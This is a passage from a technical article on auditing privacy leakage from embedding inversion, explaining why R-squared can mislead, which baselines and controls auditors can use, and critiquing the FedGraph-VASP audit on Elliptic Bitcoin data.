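where *s*ₓ̂ and *s*ₓ are the standard deviations of the reconstructions and the true values, and *b* is the difference between their averages. Both subtracted terms are squares, so R-squared can never exceed *r*². In the example the averages agree, but the reconstructions vary only 35 per cent as much as the true amounts. This makes the middle term 0.08.

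The difference between correlation and R-squared can be far larger. In *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, Li (2017) simulated predictions that were always 0.6 times the true value. The correlation was perfect, but R-squared was only 0.33. With a factor of 0.3, R-squared was −1.06. Li concludes that *r* and *r*² are the wrong measures of accuracy, which is right when people will use the predictions as they stand.

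An adversary, however, can correct its predictions before using them. A few held-out pairs of features and embeddings would be enough to discover the factor of 0.6, and dividing by it would recover every value exactly. In the example of the five customers, multiplying each reconstruction's distance from 300 by 1.83 would raise R-squared to 0.40. *r*² is therefore useful for assessing privacy, because it is the R-squared that the best straight-line correction would achieve.

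A decoder that outputs the conditional mean needs no such correction. Its reconstructions have the right average, and their standard deviation is *r* times that of the true values, so R-squared and *r*² agree apart from chance differences in the test sample. If an audit finds a clear gap between them, the decoder could have been better, and R-squared understates the leakage.

### Averaging over features

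A mean R-squared of 0.32 over 100 features can describe two different recoveries. The decoder may reach 0.32 on every feature, so the adversary gets only an approximate value for each. It may also recover 32 features exactly and nothing about the other 68, which gives the adversary 32 exact values, possibly including salary or medical spending.

R-squared can differ greatly depending on how the features' scores are combined. By default, scikit-learn averages them with equal weight. It can also weight each score by the feature's variance, or return a separate score for each feature.

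The purchase amounts have a variance of 20,000 and an R-squared of 0.32, and the daily purchase counts have a variance of 2. The uniform average of the two scores is 0.66 if the decoder recovers the counts exactly and 0.16 if it learns nothing about them. The variance-weighted average is about 0.32 in both cases and differs only in the fourth decimal place, so a reader could not tell from it whether the adversary knew how often each customer shops.

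A pooled score divides the sum of squared errors across all features by the sum of squared distances from the averages, then subtracts the result from one. If each feature keeps its own average, this equals the variance-weighted score. Bourne and Allison's reconstruction ratio is pooled the same way, so it equals the square root of one minus the pooled R-squared. Scaling every feature to a variance of 1 first makes the uniform and pooled scores agree.

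A pooled score is badly misleading if the auditor puts all values in one list and uses a single average. The purchase amounts average 300 and the counts average 3, so the overall average is 151.5. A decoder that always outputs 300 for the amount and 3 for the count recovers nothing about any individual customer, but it would still score 0.69 because its outputs are much closer to the true values overall than a constant guess of 151.5.

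Features that don't vary in the test sample cause another problem because they make the denominator of R-squared zero. By default, scikit-learn gives such a feature a score of 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise. In one of its examples, an error of a hundred-millionth in a single prediction changes the score from 1 to 0. If 10 of 100 features are constant and the reconstruction matches them exactly, they add 0.10 to the uniform average without revealing anything about any individual.

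### Averaging over records

The same thing happens across customers. Suppose the decoder recovers the exact purchase amounts of 10 customers out of 1,000 and predicts the average for the other 990. If the ten are typical customers, R-squared is about 0.01. Their purchase amounts are fully exposed, yet most readers would take this score to mean that the embeddings are safe. The harm is greater if the adversary can tell which ten reconstructions are exact.

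*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, notes that a membership inference attack can look harmless on average even if it identifies one per cent of the records with near certainty and guesses randomly on the rest. It adds that outliers and other difficult records repeatedly turn out to leak more, and it recommends reporting how leakage is distributed over the records. The argument applies equally to reconstruction.

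An auditor can't calculate R-squared for each customer, because a single value has no variation to compare the error with. The auditor can instead list each customer's error and report, for example, the median and the smallest one per cent. Another option is the hit rate, the share of values the adversary recovers to within a stated margin. With a margin of 50 euros, the decoder in the worked example hits three of the five amounts, compared with one for always answering 300.

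### The case for R-squared, and where it fails for privacy

Chicco et al. (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, argue that R-squared should be the standard measure for numerical predictions in every field, mainly because most alternatives have no upper limit. An MSE of 0.7 can belong to an excellent model or a useless one, depending on how much the data vary, whereas an R-squared of 0.8 indicates a good model whatever the scale of the data. On the same test data, R-squared can also replace MSE without changing how models rank.

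The only alternative to R-squared with fixed limits in the comparison by Chicco et al. is SMAPE, which averages each error as a percentage of the true and predicted values. They show that SMAPE can make a poor model look far too good. If the true values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 and the model always predicts 1, the predictions are 88 per cent correct by SMAPE, but R-squared is −0.35. They acknowledge that a negative R-squared doesn't show how bad a model is.

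The argument is sound for comparing decoders on the same numerical feature. It also works for the example with the seven values, because anyone could answer 1 every time without seeing an embedding. But Chicco et al. want to know whether a model's predictions are reliable as a whole, and a privacy auditor wants to know what an adversary can learn about individuals. Another of their examples shows the difference. The true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the predictions are exactly right except for ten values, which the model predicts as 0. If the ten are the smallest values, R-squared is 0.995. If they are the largest, it is −0.10. Chicco et al. consider this sensitivity to large errors an advantage of R-squared. In an audit, however, an attack that recovered the values of 90 out of 100 customers exactly could score worse than no attack at all.

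This is a particular problem for financial data, which often have heavy tails, with many small amounts and a few enormous ones. Suppose five customers spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 10,000 euros. A decoder that predicts 25 euros for each of the first four and 10,000 for the last has an R-squared above 0.9999, although it doesn't distinguish between the first four customers. A decoder that predicts those four amounts exactly but gives 1,000 euros for the last scores −0.02. With heavy tails, a high R-squared may therefore require only one correct prediction, although Chicco et al. write that it requires correct predictions for most of the values. Calculating R-squared on the logarithms of the amounts reduces the problem, because an error by a factor of two then counts the same for small and large amounts.

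Categorical features don't fit the formula well either. If a retailer codes grocers as 1, pharmacies as 2 and casinos as 3, mistaking a grocer for a casino adds four times as much squared error as mistaking it for a pharmacy, even though the codes are arbitrary. Using a separate yes/no column for each category avoids this, but the score is still hard to interpret. If half of all customers own a car, a decoder that is equally sure of every answer and gets about 78 per cent of them right has an R-squared of about 0.32. If one per cent of customers buy insulin, a decoder that identifies about a third of them with certainty, wrongly flags no one and learns nothing about the other customers also scores about 0.32. For such features, an auditor should report the share of correct answers and the share of affected people found, alongside the same figures for an adversary who always guesses the most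 common answer.

R-squared also doesn't account for which features are sensitive. The 2026 *SoK* warns that a low average score for a table can hide the exact recovery of one particularly sensitive feature, and recommends reporting separate results for the features that matter most. Bourne and Allison's framework lets the analyst choose where to measure error, such as on one attribute or one region of an image. An auditor can likewise calculate R-squared for the sensitive features alone. The auditor should choose those features before the attack, so that nobody can select the ones with the most reassuring scores.

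### Measures for images, text and matched records

Besides SSIM, papers on images often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE),

in decibels. It is therefore MSE on a different scale, on which higher values mean a closer match. At 20 decibels, the typical error is a tenth of the full range from black to white.

*FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses PSNR to compare how much different federated systems leak. Images reconstructed from the intermediate features in split federated learning, which are embeddings, had a PSNR of 32 to 39 decibels. That is a typical error of 1 to 2.5 per cent of the brightness range, so the embeddings offered practically no protection. With the paper's own system, the PSNR fell as low as 6.9 decibels. A plain mid-grey picture always reaches at least 6.0, because no pixel can differ from it by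 more than half the range.

Low values are weaker evidence of protection when a defence is trained to produce them. Zhao and colleagues train their encoder to lower PSNR and SSIM between an image and its re-encoded version. But a photographic negative also has a low PSNR, and it shows every detail of the original.

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two images, so it reflects what a viewer would notice better than a pixel-by-pixel error does. It can still mislead in both directions. The 2026 *SoK* notes that a high SSIM may come mostly from an irrelevant background, and that a visibly flawed face may still be recognisable. If the subject's identity needs protecting, the auditor should also test whether a person or a face-recognition program can identify them.

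The measures differ most on poor reconstructions. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, compared SSIM and PSNR scores across a range of attacks. The correlation between them was 0.429 for all attacks and 0.993 once the low-quality reconstructions were left out. Almost any measure will show that a reconstruction is nearly perfect, but the result for partial recovery depends heavily on the measure.

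Text requires other measures, such as edit similarity. This measure counts the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, divides the count by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If the original is "Pay 900 euros to Anna" and the reconstruction is "Pay 100 euros to Anna", one of 21 characters is wrong and the similarity is 0.95, but the amount is off by 800 euros. The reconstruction "Anna gets 900 euros" has a much lower similarity but reveals both the recipient and the correct amount. An auditor therefore needs to check names, amounts and other sensitive details separately.

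For tables, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, use a hit rate, the share of whole original records that the reconstructed data match. They consider an attack unsuccessful if this rate is below 0.09 or, for images, if the SSIM is below 0.3. These thresholds make defences easy to compare, but they shouldn't be taken as limits of acceptable harm. An attack on a table of 100,000 customers could match almost 9,000 of them and still count as unsuccessful.

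| Measure | Used for | Exact recovery | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | Numerical features | 1 | Exact recovery of a few features or people |
| Hit rate | Tables | 1 | Near misses just outside the margin |
| PSNR | Images | No upper limit | Recognisable content with the wrong brightness |
| SSIM | Images | 1 | Whether the similar parts are the private ones |
| Edit similarity | Text | 1 | Paraphrases, and small errors in important details |

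### What to report beside the score

An audit that gives R-squared should also give enough information to interpret it:

- **The calculation.** This includes how the auditor scaled the features, combined their scores and handled constant ones, and which data supplied the average.
- **A score for each feature.** With hundreds of features, a chart of all the scores is enough, as long as the sensitive ones appear by name.
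- **The spread over records.** Hit rates at two or three margins show how many people the attack affects and how closely.
- **The squared correlation.** If it is well above R-squared, a simple correction would improve the attack.
- **The uncertainty.** *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) describes standard errors and confidence intervals for scores on unseen data, and a test of whether the true score is above zero. Training the decoder several times from different random starting points shows how much of the result was luck.
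- **The attack.** The score applies to one decoder with a certain size, training time and amount of auxiliary data.
- **The score of an informed guess.** A bank that knows a customer's income can usually guess purchases better than the average does, even without an embedding.

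## How much of the score comes from the embedding and not from prior knowledge?

R-squared compares a decoder with guessing the average, but a bank that knows its customers' incomes can beat that guess before the retailer sends any embeddings. Leakage from the embedding is therefore only the improvement over the baseline predictor, which is the best guess an adversary could make without the embedding. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), which examines attacks on privacy mechanisms, defines its baseline in the same way, as the best reconstruction without access to the mechanism's output.

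### Why a score can be too high or too low

Suppose a decoder reaches an R-squared of 0.32 on purchase amounts, and the bank could have reached 0.25 from incomes alone. The embedding may then mostly separate well-off customers from the rest, which the bank could already do.

Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives a starker example. An attack on an anonymised table of professions predicts people's sex correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the people are construction workers and 98 per cent of construction workers are men, always answering "male" would do as well.

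The US Census Bureau faced this problem with its own data. In 2019, according to Francis, John Abowd reported that an attack on the published tables of the 2010 census had correctly reconstructed the records of 46 per cent of the population. Two years later, Ruggles and Van Riper got similar quality by assigning characteristics at random from national statistics. Francis then showed that guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each census block predicted these attributes better than the attack did. In 2023, Abowd and colleagues published a revised analysis that excluded everyone in their block's majority. Among the remaining people, the attack predicted race and ethnicity with 95 per cent precision for about 900,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of the population.

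A low score from the embedding alone can also hide leakage, because the adversary can combine the embedding with what it already knows. Suppose an embedding contains a customer's total spending, and a bank that sees all card payments wants to infer the cash payments. Card and cash spending are independent, and card spending has nine times the variance of cash spending. The total alone predicts cash spending with an R-squared of only 0.10, and the card payments alone don't help predict it at all. But the bank can subtract the card payments from the total and recover every cash amount exactly.

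### Attribute inference compared with imputation

In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value in a record from the known ones. An attribute inference attack has the same goal, but the adversary also has access to a model trained on the record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* how much this access helps the adversary.

In "Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?", Jayaraman and Evans built two large datasets. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and Census19 has 1,676,013 records from a 2019 US census survey. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. The Texas-100X model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the Census19 model predicted whether a person earned more than 90,000 dollars. The adversary knew every attribute in a person's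 record except one.

In their first test, Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation by a separate neural network with four attacks that query the model. They did this for gender and race in the census data and gender and ethnicity in the hospital data, which makes sixteen comparisons. Imputation was more accurate in ten. In four of the other six, it was one to five percentage points less accurate than an attack that itself includes imputation. Three of the four attacks often did no better than always guessing the most common value.

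Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare values, so in a second test the adversary had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (in the hospital data) or Asian (in the census data) from 10,000 candidates. Jayaraman and Evans also introduced a white-box attack, which finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates most closely with the sensitive value and ranks the candidates by that activity. The table shows the percentage of correct picks when the adversary's auxiliary records came from the same population as the training data.

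| Dataset and method | 5,000 auxiliary records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Texas-100X, black-box attack | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Texas-100X, white-box attack | 49 | 52 | 47 |
| Census19, imputation | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Census19, black-box attack | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Census19, white-box attack | 85 | 82 | 67 |

Random guessing would be right 28 per cent of the time in the hospital data and 6 per cent in the census data, so the black-box attack alone did no better than chance. Jayaraman and Evans repeated the test with auxiliary records from unrepresentative hospitals and regions, making eighteen settings in total, and imputation beat the black-box attack in seventeen of them. Combining the two seldom improved on imputation alone by more than the margin of error.

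The white-box attack beat imputation in thirteen of the eighteen settings and did worse in the other five, all of which gave the adversary 5,000 auxiliary records. A model can therefore reveal more than imputation does when the adversary has white-box access but few records of its own, because the model's weights make up for the missing records. Even with 5,000 records, the attack found some patients whom imputation missed. In the hospital data, it confidently labelled as Hispanic about 76 patients whom imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic, and about 39 of those labels were correct.

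When Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 were still exposed, so withholding their data would not have protected them. The researchers concluded that the model had revealed statistical patterns in the population rather than facts about individual training records.

These results don't transfer directly to embedding inversion. Jayaraman and Evans's adversary has to guess the missing attribute and enter that guess into the model, whereas a retailer computes each embedding from the customer's true purchases. An embedding can therefore contain information about one person that couldn't be learned from any amount of population data, though a positive score alone doesn't prove that it does.

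### How informed should the baseline be?

*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison on graphs, including one of credit defaulters. Its imputation method fills in an account's missing feature from its neighbours' values. For yes/no features, also querying the model made the results slightly worse when the adversary knew none of the sensitive values. When the adversary knew half of them, queries improved the results by 21 per cent on one dataset.

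Olatunji and colleagues conclude that black-box access generally reveals no more than imputation does. This conclusion seems less certain for numerical features, because a method that queried the model had the lowest error on both datasets that had them. Their adversary also never saw an embedding.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argue in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that imputation usually has an unrealistic advantage because it uses auxiliary data with exactly the same distribution as the victim's. On the Adult census data, imputation with this advantage was right 74 per cent of the time, while two black-box attacks were right 70 to 71 per cent of the time. Imputation fell to 65 per cent when the auxiliary data came from a different distribution. They therefore want to compare attacks with this more realistic imputation, since an outsider could do no better without the model.

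Francis argues for the opposite, computing the baseline from the original data with only the target person removed and using whichever prediction method works best. He reasons that a dataset can't violate the privacy of someone who isn't in it and is independent of those who are, so whatever an adversary could infer about a person from everyone else's records is no loss of that person's privacy.

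Francis's baseline measures how much privacy a customer loses because their own record was used, and the practical baseline measures how much a particular recipient learns from the exchange. When banks exchange embeddings, the receiving bank's own accounts are the natural source for the practical baseline. An audit should report both, because a large gain over the practical baseline harms customers even if part of it comes from population patterns.

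Some studies of federated learning use a much weaker baseline. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) compare gender-inference attacks against random guessing, which is right half the time, and assume that the adversary doesn't know how the data are distributed. This comparison can't show how much of an attack's accuracy comes from leakage and how much from imputation.

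Even with a strong baseline, averages alone can conceal harm. Kabir and colleagues tested each attack on the tenth of the Adult records for which it made its most confident predictions. On these records, the two black-box attacks were right about 87 per cent of the time and ideal imputation 78 per cent, although ideal imputation was more accurate on the full dataset.

### The incremental measure

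To measure what the embedding adds, an auditor trains one decoder on the features *b* that the adversary already knows and another on *b* together with the embedding *z*. The incremental measure is

[R²(*b*, *z*) − R²(*b*)] / [1 − R²(*b*)].

The numerator is the improvement due to the embedding, and the denominator is the largest improvement still possible. If the bank reaches an R-squared of 0.25 from incomes alone and 0.32 with the embedding added, the result is 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 0.093, so the embedding provides about 9 per cent of the improvement that was still possible.

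Since 1 − R² is the squared error divided by the variance, the variance cancels and the measure becomes

1 − MSE(*b*, *z*) / MSE(*b*).

This score is therefore an R-squared with the informed guess in place of the average. For the five customers in the earlier example, an R-squared of 0.25 would mean a typical error of 122 euros instead of 141, and 0.32 would mean 117. Most of the improvement comes from incomes.

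Research on what neural networks represent internally uses a closely related measure. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain from adding a representation to a baseline by the "headroom" between the baseline's score and the ceiling, which is the highest score the full input allows. In embedding inversion, the raw feature is part of the input, so the ceiling is 1.

The second decoder must receive the known features and the embedding together. Subtracting R²(*b*) from the score of the embedding alone, R²(*z*), can understate the leakage, because the embedding may lack information the adversary already has. In the example with cash and card payments, that subtraction gives 0.10, while the true incremental value is 1. For the same reason, a published R-squared for the embedding alone can't be converted into an incremental score.

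| R² without embedding | R² with embedding | Difference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 90% |

Francis uses a formula of the same form for categorical attributes and prefers it to the plain difference, which would give the middle two rows the same score. He also warns that when the baseline is already close to 1, a tiny improvement produces a huge score and may be only measurement error. In the last row, the bank already knew the five customers' amounts quite well, and the typical error would fall from 14 euros to less than 5. An audit should therefore report both R-squared values alongside the incremental one.

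### Typical values and leaked pairs

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much depends on the baseline. In *DECOY*, Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026) consider a data owner who sends encoded time series to an outside provider for model training. They compare their protective encoding, Decoy, with several others, including SiloFuse, which shares the embeddings from a private encoder. In one test, the provider obtains the true values of a few time series and their encodings, trains decoders on these pairs and applies them to other series.

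Segalini and colleagues divide the attack's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the midpoint of the known range, so a score of 1 means the attack does no better than guessing the midpoint. They also report the error of always guessing the average of the leaked values. This control shows how much the provider gains just from learning typical values.

On the FingerMovements dataset, two leaked time series brought the error down to about 0.12 for SiloFuse but only to about 0.85 for Decoy. Predicting the average of the leaked values also gave an error of about 0.85, so the SiloFuse embeddings cut that error by about 86 per cent and the Decoy encodings barely reduced it. Some decoders also used other data that the owner shares openly, but this can't explain the SiloFuse result, because the same data were available in the attack on Decoy. With 128 leaked series, the error was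 about 0.02 for both SiloFuse and one version of Decoy, so the resistance to inversion lasted only while few series had leaked.

The result was different on the Heartbeat dataset, where the true values occupy a small part of the known range. There, the average of two leaked series was over a thousand times more accurate than the midpoint. Decoders attacking Decoy stayed close to this average, so its encodings revealed very little beyond typical values. Measured against the midpoint, the same decoders removed more than 99.9 per cent of the squared error, which would make Decoy seem to have failed almost completely. For SiloFuse, the decoders reduced the error below that of the average by a factor of six to eight, which corresponds to an incremental score of 0.83 to 0.88.

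### Controls an auditor can run

The most important control is a baseline decoder that receives only the adversary's own features. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a convenient way to set it up. The baseline has the same size and structure as the attack decoder but receives zeros in place of the embedding. The auditor should train both on the same records and tune the baseline as carefully as the attack, since a poor baseline makes the embedding look more revealing than it is. It's also worth trying other prediction methods for the baseline and keeping the best.

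Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. Francis mentions banking data with joint accounts. If one spouse's record is in the baseline's training data and the other's is in the test set, the baseline may copy the answer, and the embedding will seem to add nothing. The auditor should keep such records on the same side of the split.

For the shuffled control, the auditor randomly pairs each customer's record with another customer's embedding, then trains a new decoder. The decoder's score should fall to the baseline if it also receives the known features, and to about zero if it doesn't. A clearly higher score suggests a fault in the evaluation, such as computing R-squared with a single average across features on different scales.

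The auditor needs to retrain the decoder on shuffled embeddings to get a fair baseline. If the auditor shuffles only the test embeddings, the original decoder still treats each embedding as if it belonged to the right person, so it predicts the wrong person's features. A decoder that outputs the conditional mean and has an R-squared of 0.32 on the correct embeddings would score about −0.32 on the shuffled ones. Subtracting that score as the baseline would double the apparent leakage.

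The auditor can also shuffle embeddings within groups, for example by exchanging them only between customers with similar incomes. If the retrained decoder still does well, the embedding mainly reveals which group a customer belongs to. Any drop from the unshuffled score measures what the embedding reveals about individuals beyond their group.

An untrained encoder, with the same architecture as the real one but random weights, shows how much information passes through the network regardless of what it has learned. An attack on its embeddings can score high because 128 random combinations of thirty features can preserve nearly everything about them. If these embeddings are as easy to invert as the real encoder's, training didn't cause the leak, but the real embeddings still reveal the features. An evaluation should therefore never subtract the untrained encoder's score from the attack's score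 as if it measured prior knowledge.

A related control uses an encoder trained on other people's records. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares a target model with one that has the same architecture and settings but a separate training set, to isolate what the target model memorised. To apply this to embeddings, the auditor would pass the same customers' records through both encoders and train a decoder for each. If both decoders recover the features equally well, the leak comes from computing the embedding and not from memorised training data. In that case, leaving a customer out of the training set would not protect them, because the retailer would still send their embedding whenever the bank requested a prediction.

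## What did the audit that reported an R-squared of 0.32 show?

The R-squared of 0.32 comes from *FedGraph-VASP*, which Commey and colleagues posted in January 2026. They tried to invert their own system's embeddings and concluded that customers' transaction details stay confidential. They based this conclusion on one decoder and three summary figures.

### How the firms exchange embeddings

The system is meant for virtual asset service providers (VASPs), such as cryptocurrency exchanges. Launderers move money through several of these firms and across several blockchains, so each firm sees only part of the route. All firms train the same two-layer GraphSAGE network, whose embeddings have 128 numbers. Training takes 50 rounds, and each round has four steps:

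1. A server sends every firm the current weights.
2. Each firm trains the network on its own graph for three passes.
3. It computes the embeddings of its boundary accounts, encrypts them, and sends them to the server together with its new weights.
4. The server averages the weights and passes on the other firms' embeddings.

In the next round, each firm uses the embeddings it received as a second training target. It minimises

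*L* = *L*ᶜˡᵃˢˢⁱᶠʸ + *λ* · (1/|*B*|) Σᵥ (1 − cos(*h*ᵥ, *h′*ᵥ)),

where the first term is the error in telling licit from illicit nodes, *B* is the set of boundary accounts, *h*ᵥ is the firm's own embedding of account *v* and *h′*ᵥ is the one it received. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the second term pulls two firms' embeddings of the same account together. Commey and colleagues set its weight *λ* to 0.1. Unlike in the general protocol described earlier, the received embeddings never enter the average over neighbours.

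### What the exchange bought

The main experiments use the Elliptic dataset, which Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* for research on detecting illicit payments. The dataset is a graph whose nodes are 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and whose edges are 234,355 payment flows between them. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic labelled 4,545 of the transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit, and left the rest unlabelled.

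Commey and colleagues divided this graph among three simulated firms using two methods. The Louvain algorithm, which keeps closely connected nodes together, left only 0.24 per cent of the edges between firms. The second method, METIS, left 33 per cent. They also tested the system on an Ethereum dataset with 9,841 nodes. Their score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that are illicit) and recall (the share of illicit nodes that the model flags).

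| Method | Bitcoin, 0.24% of edges between firms | Bitcoin, 33% | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 0.389 | 0.468 | 0.785 |
| FedSage+ | 0.453 | 0.565 | 0.855 |
| Federated averaging | 0.499 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| FedGraph-VASP | 0.508 | 0.633 | 0.635 |

FedGraph-VASP adds the exchange of embeddings to federated averaging, so only the comparison with federated averaging measures what the exchange contributes. FedGraph-VASP scores 0.009 and 0.004 higher on the two Bitcoin divisions and 0.005 lower on Ethereum. Commey and colleagues emphasise their 12.1 per cent improvement over FedSage+, an earlier method that generates artificial neighbours to replace the ones a firm cannot see.

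These differences may be due to chance. Commey and colleagues averaged five runs and mention standard deviations and significance tests, but they report neither for the detection scores. Raising *λ* from 0.01 to 0.5 changed F1 by at most 0.003, whereas dividing the graph between two firms instead of three raised it by 0.014. The gain in detection is uncertain, but the traffic per round rose from 131 kilobytes to 18.5 megabytes.

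Some of the figures also don't fit together. On the first division, FedSage+ has an average precision of 0.90, an average recall of 0.48 and an average F1 of 0.453. F1 always lies between precision and recall in a single run, so the average F1 can fall below both the average precision and the average recall only if recall exceeded precision in at least one run. That is hard to reconcile with averages so far apart. The traffic estimate assumes about 20,000 boundary nodes, but 0.24 per cent of the edges is about 560 edges, which have at most 1,120 endpoints.

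The gain was probably small partly because the exchange directly involved only the boundary nodes, which made up fewer than one per cent of the transactions. The experiment also lacks a natural counterpart to a shared account. Louvain assigns each transaction to a single firm, and Commey and colleagues don't explain where a transaction's second embedding comes from.

Another likely reason is that each simulated firm's data already contained information about other firms' transactions. Elliptic provides 166 features for each transaction, and Weber and colleagues describe 72 of them as summaries of the neighbouring transactions, such as the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of their fees. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, reconstructed most of the features from the blockchain and found that these summaries cover all neighbours, including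 those outside the dataset. Dividing the graph therefore removes the edges between firms but leaves summaries of the transactions those edges connected to.

The absolute scores deserve caution too. Šafář and colleagues found that Elliptic computed many features as of a date after the test period, so they contain information that a firm would not have had at the time. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, studied an extension of the dataset in which the task is to classify addresses. When they trained a random forest only on earlier addresses and tested it on later ones, its F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.257. It rose slightly, to 0.291, when they also removed later information from the features. Such problems would affect every method in the table, so they give little evidence about the ranking, but 0.508 may overstate how well such a system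 would detect new laundering.

### Do the audit's figures agree?

For the inversion test, Commey and colleagues trained a decoder with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units to map the embeddings back to the raw features. They report a mean squared error of 0.581, an R-squared of 0.32 and a Pearson correlation of 0.585.

If all three figures are pooled over the same values, the variance of those values is 0.581 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.85. But Šafář and colleagues found that every Elliptic feature except the time step has a variance of 1 across the dataset. With that variance, a mean squared error of 0.581 would give an R-squared of 0.42, and the typical error would fall by 24 per cent instead of 17.5 per cent.

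The correlation helps to choose between the two. Its square is 0.34, and R-squared can't exceed the squared correlation on the same values. A pooled score of 0.42 is therefore impossible, and the variance of the tested values can't have been more than about 0.88. A lower variance in the test sample is plausible because many features have heavy tails. A few very large transactions account for much of the variance in the full dataset, so a sample with fewer of them varies less.

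The figures may instead be averages of separate scores for each feature, in which case they need not satisfy these relations. Commey and colleagues don't give the averaging method. If the figures are pooled, the closeness of 0.32 and 0.34 suggests that rescaling the decoder's output would help the adversary very little, though a better decoder remains possible.

### What the decoder had to reconstruct

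Commey and colleagues interpret the score as protection for "specific transaction amounts, timing patterns, and behavioral features", but most of the 166 features are none of these. Seventy-two summarise neighbouring transactions, and Weber and colleagues call the other 94 local. Šafář and colleagues found that only 21 of the local features describe the transaction itself, for example its volume, fee and number of inputs. The other 73 summarise the histories of the addresses involved, such as how much they have received in total and how long they have been active.

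The average score is therefore almost no guide to how well an adversary could recover the transaction's own details. Suppose 0.32 is an equally weighted average over all 166 features. The 21 features of the transaction itself could then have an R-squared of 1, with the other 145 averaging 0.22, or an R-squared of 0, with the others averaging 0.37. In the first case an adversary would recover every amount exactly, and in the second it would learn nothing about them beyond the average. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require a separate score for each feature, and the audit has none.

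The neighbour summaries probably make the inversion easier in some respects. Many of them are correlated, so a decoder that recovers one can estimate several others. They also give the encoder extra copies of a transaction's values. If transaction B has only one predecessor, A, then the minimum and maximum volume among B's predecessors are both A's volume. When the network averages over A's neighbours, B's features bring A's own volume back into A's embedding. A firm's internal records might contain fewer such copies, so the same decoder could score lower on them.

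It's also doubtful that the features in this experiment were ever private. Weber and colleagues state that Elliptic built all of them from public information. A published map links Elliptic's anonymous transaction numbers to the blockchain and, according to Liang and colleagues, covers 99.53 per cent of the transactions. Šafář and colleagues identified the rest by computing the features of candidate transactions and looking for matches.

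In FedGraph-VASP, the partners know which shared node each embedding belongs to. A partner who knows the Bitcoin transaction can look up its volume and fee without any embedding. For most of these features, the informed baseline from the previous section would therefore have an R-squared close to 1, and the embedding could add almost nothing. The audit doesn't include this baseline. It is best understood as a test of the encoder that uses public data in place of the private records real firms would hold.

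Even with private records, a baseline would be needed because the recipient has its own data on every shared account. If the alignment term made the two firms' embeddings of an account identical during training, the recipient would learn nothing new from the one it received. The closer the embeddings are to identical, the less the exchange can reveal and the less it can contribute to detection.

### "Non-invertible" and partly inverted

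Commey and colleagues call the embeddings "compressed, non-invertible" in the abstract and conclusion, but the abstract also calls them "only partially invertible", and they write in the audit that the aggregation "is not a perfect one-way function". The decoder removed about a third of the squared error, which is compatible only with the two weaker descriptions.

In cryptography, a one-way function is easy to compute, but no feasible attack can find a matching input for a random output with more than a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers support such a claim with a proof that inversion would solve a problem they believe to be hard, or with years of failed attacks. Commey and colleagues offer neither, and rely instead on the network's non-linear functions and its averaging over neighbours. The embedding also compresses the input only mildly, from 166 features, many of which overlap,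 to 128 numbers. GraphSAGE as Hamilton and colleagues designed it also keeps each node's own vector separate from the average, so the averaging doesn't blur that vector.

The paper cites the partial inversion as a reason to encrypt the embeddings. The encryption combines Kyber-512, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers, with the standard cipher AES-256. It takes only 0.1 milliseconds per embedding and protects against eavesdroppers. But the attacker in the inversion test is another participating firm, which receives the embeddings decrypted, so encryption doesn't reduce the R-squared of 0.32.

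### What a curious partner could add

Every participant receives the shared weights, so each can make a training pair from every one of its own nodes. An even three-way split of the Elliptic data would give each firm about 68,000 pairs, with the same 166 columns as the victim's records.

The audit doesn't report how many pairs its decoder was trained on or whether the test nodes were new to it. The second omission matters for Elliptic because, as Šafář and colleagues point out, the features that summarise an address are the same for every transaction involving it. If the split was random, closely related records could have been in both the training and test sets, and the decoder could have scored well by memorising addresses. In that case, 0.32 would overstate how well the attack recovers features of customers the adversary has never seen.

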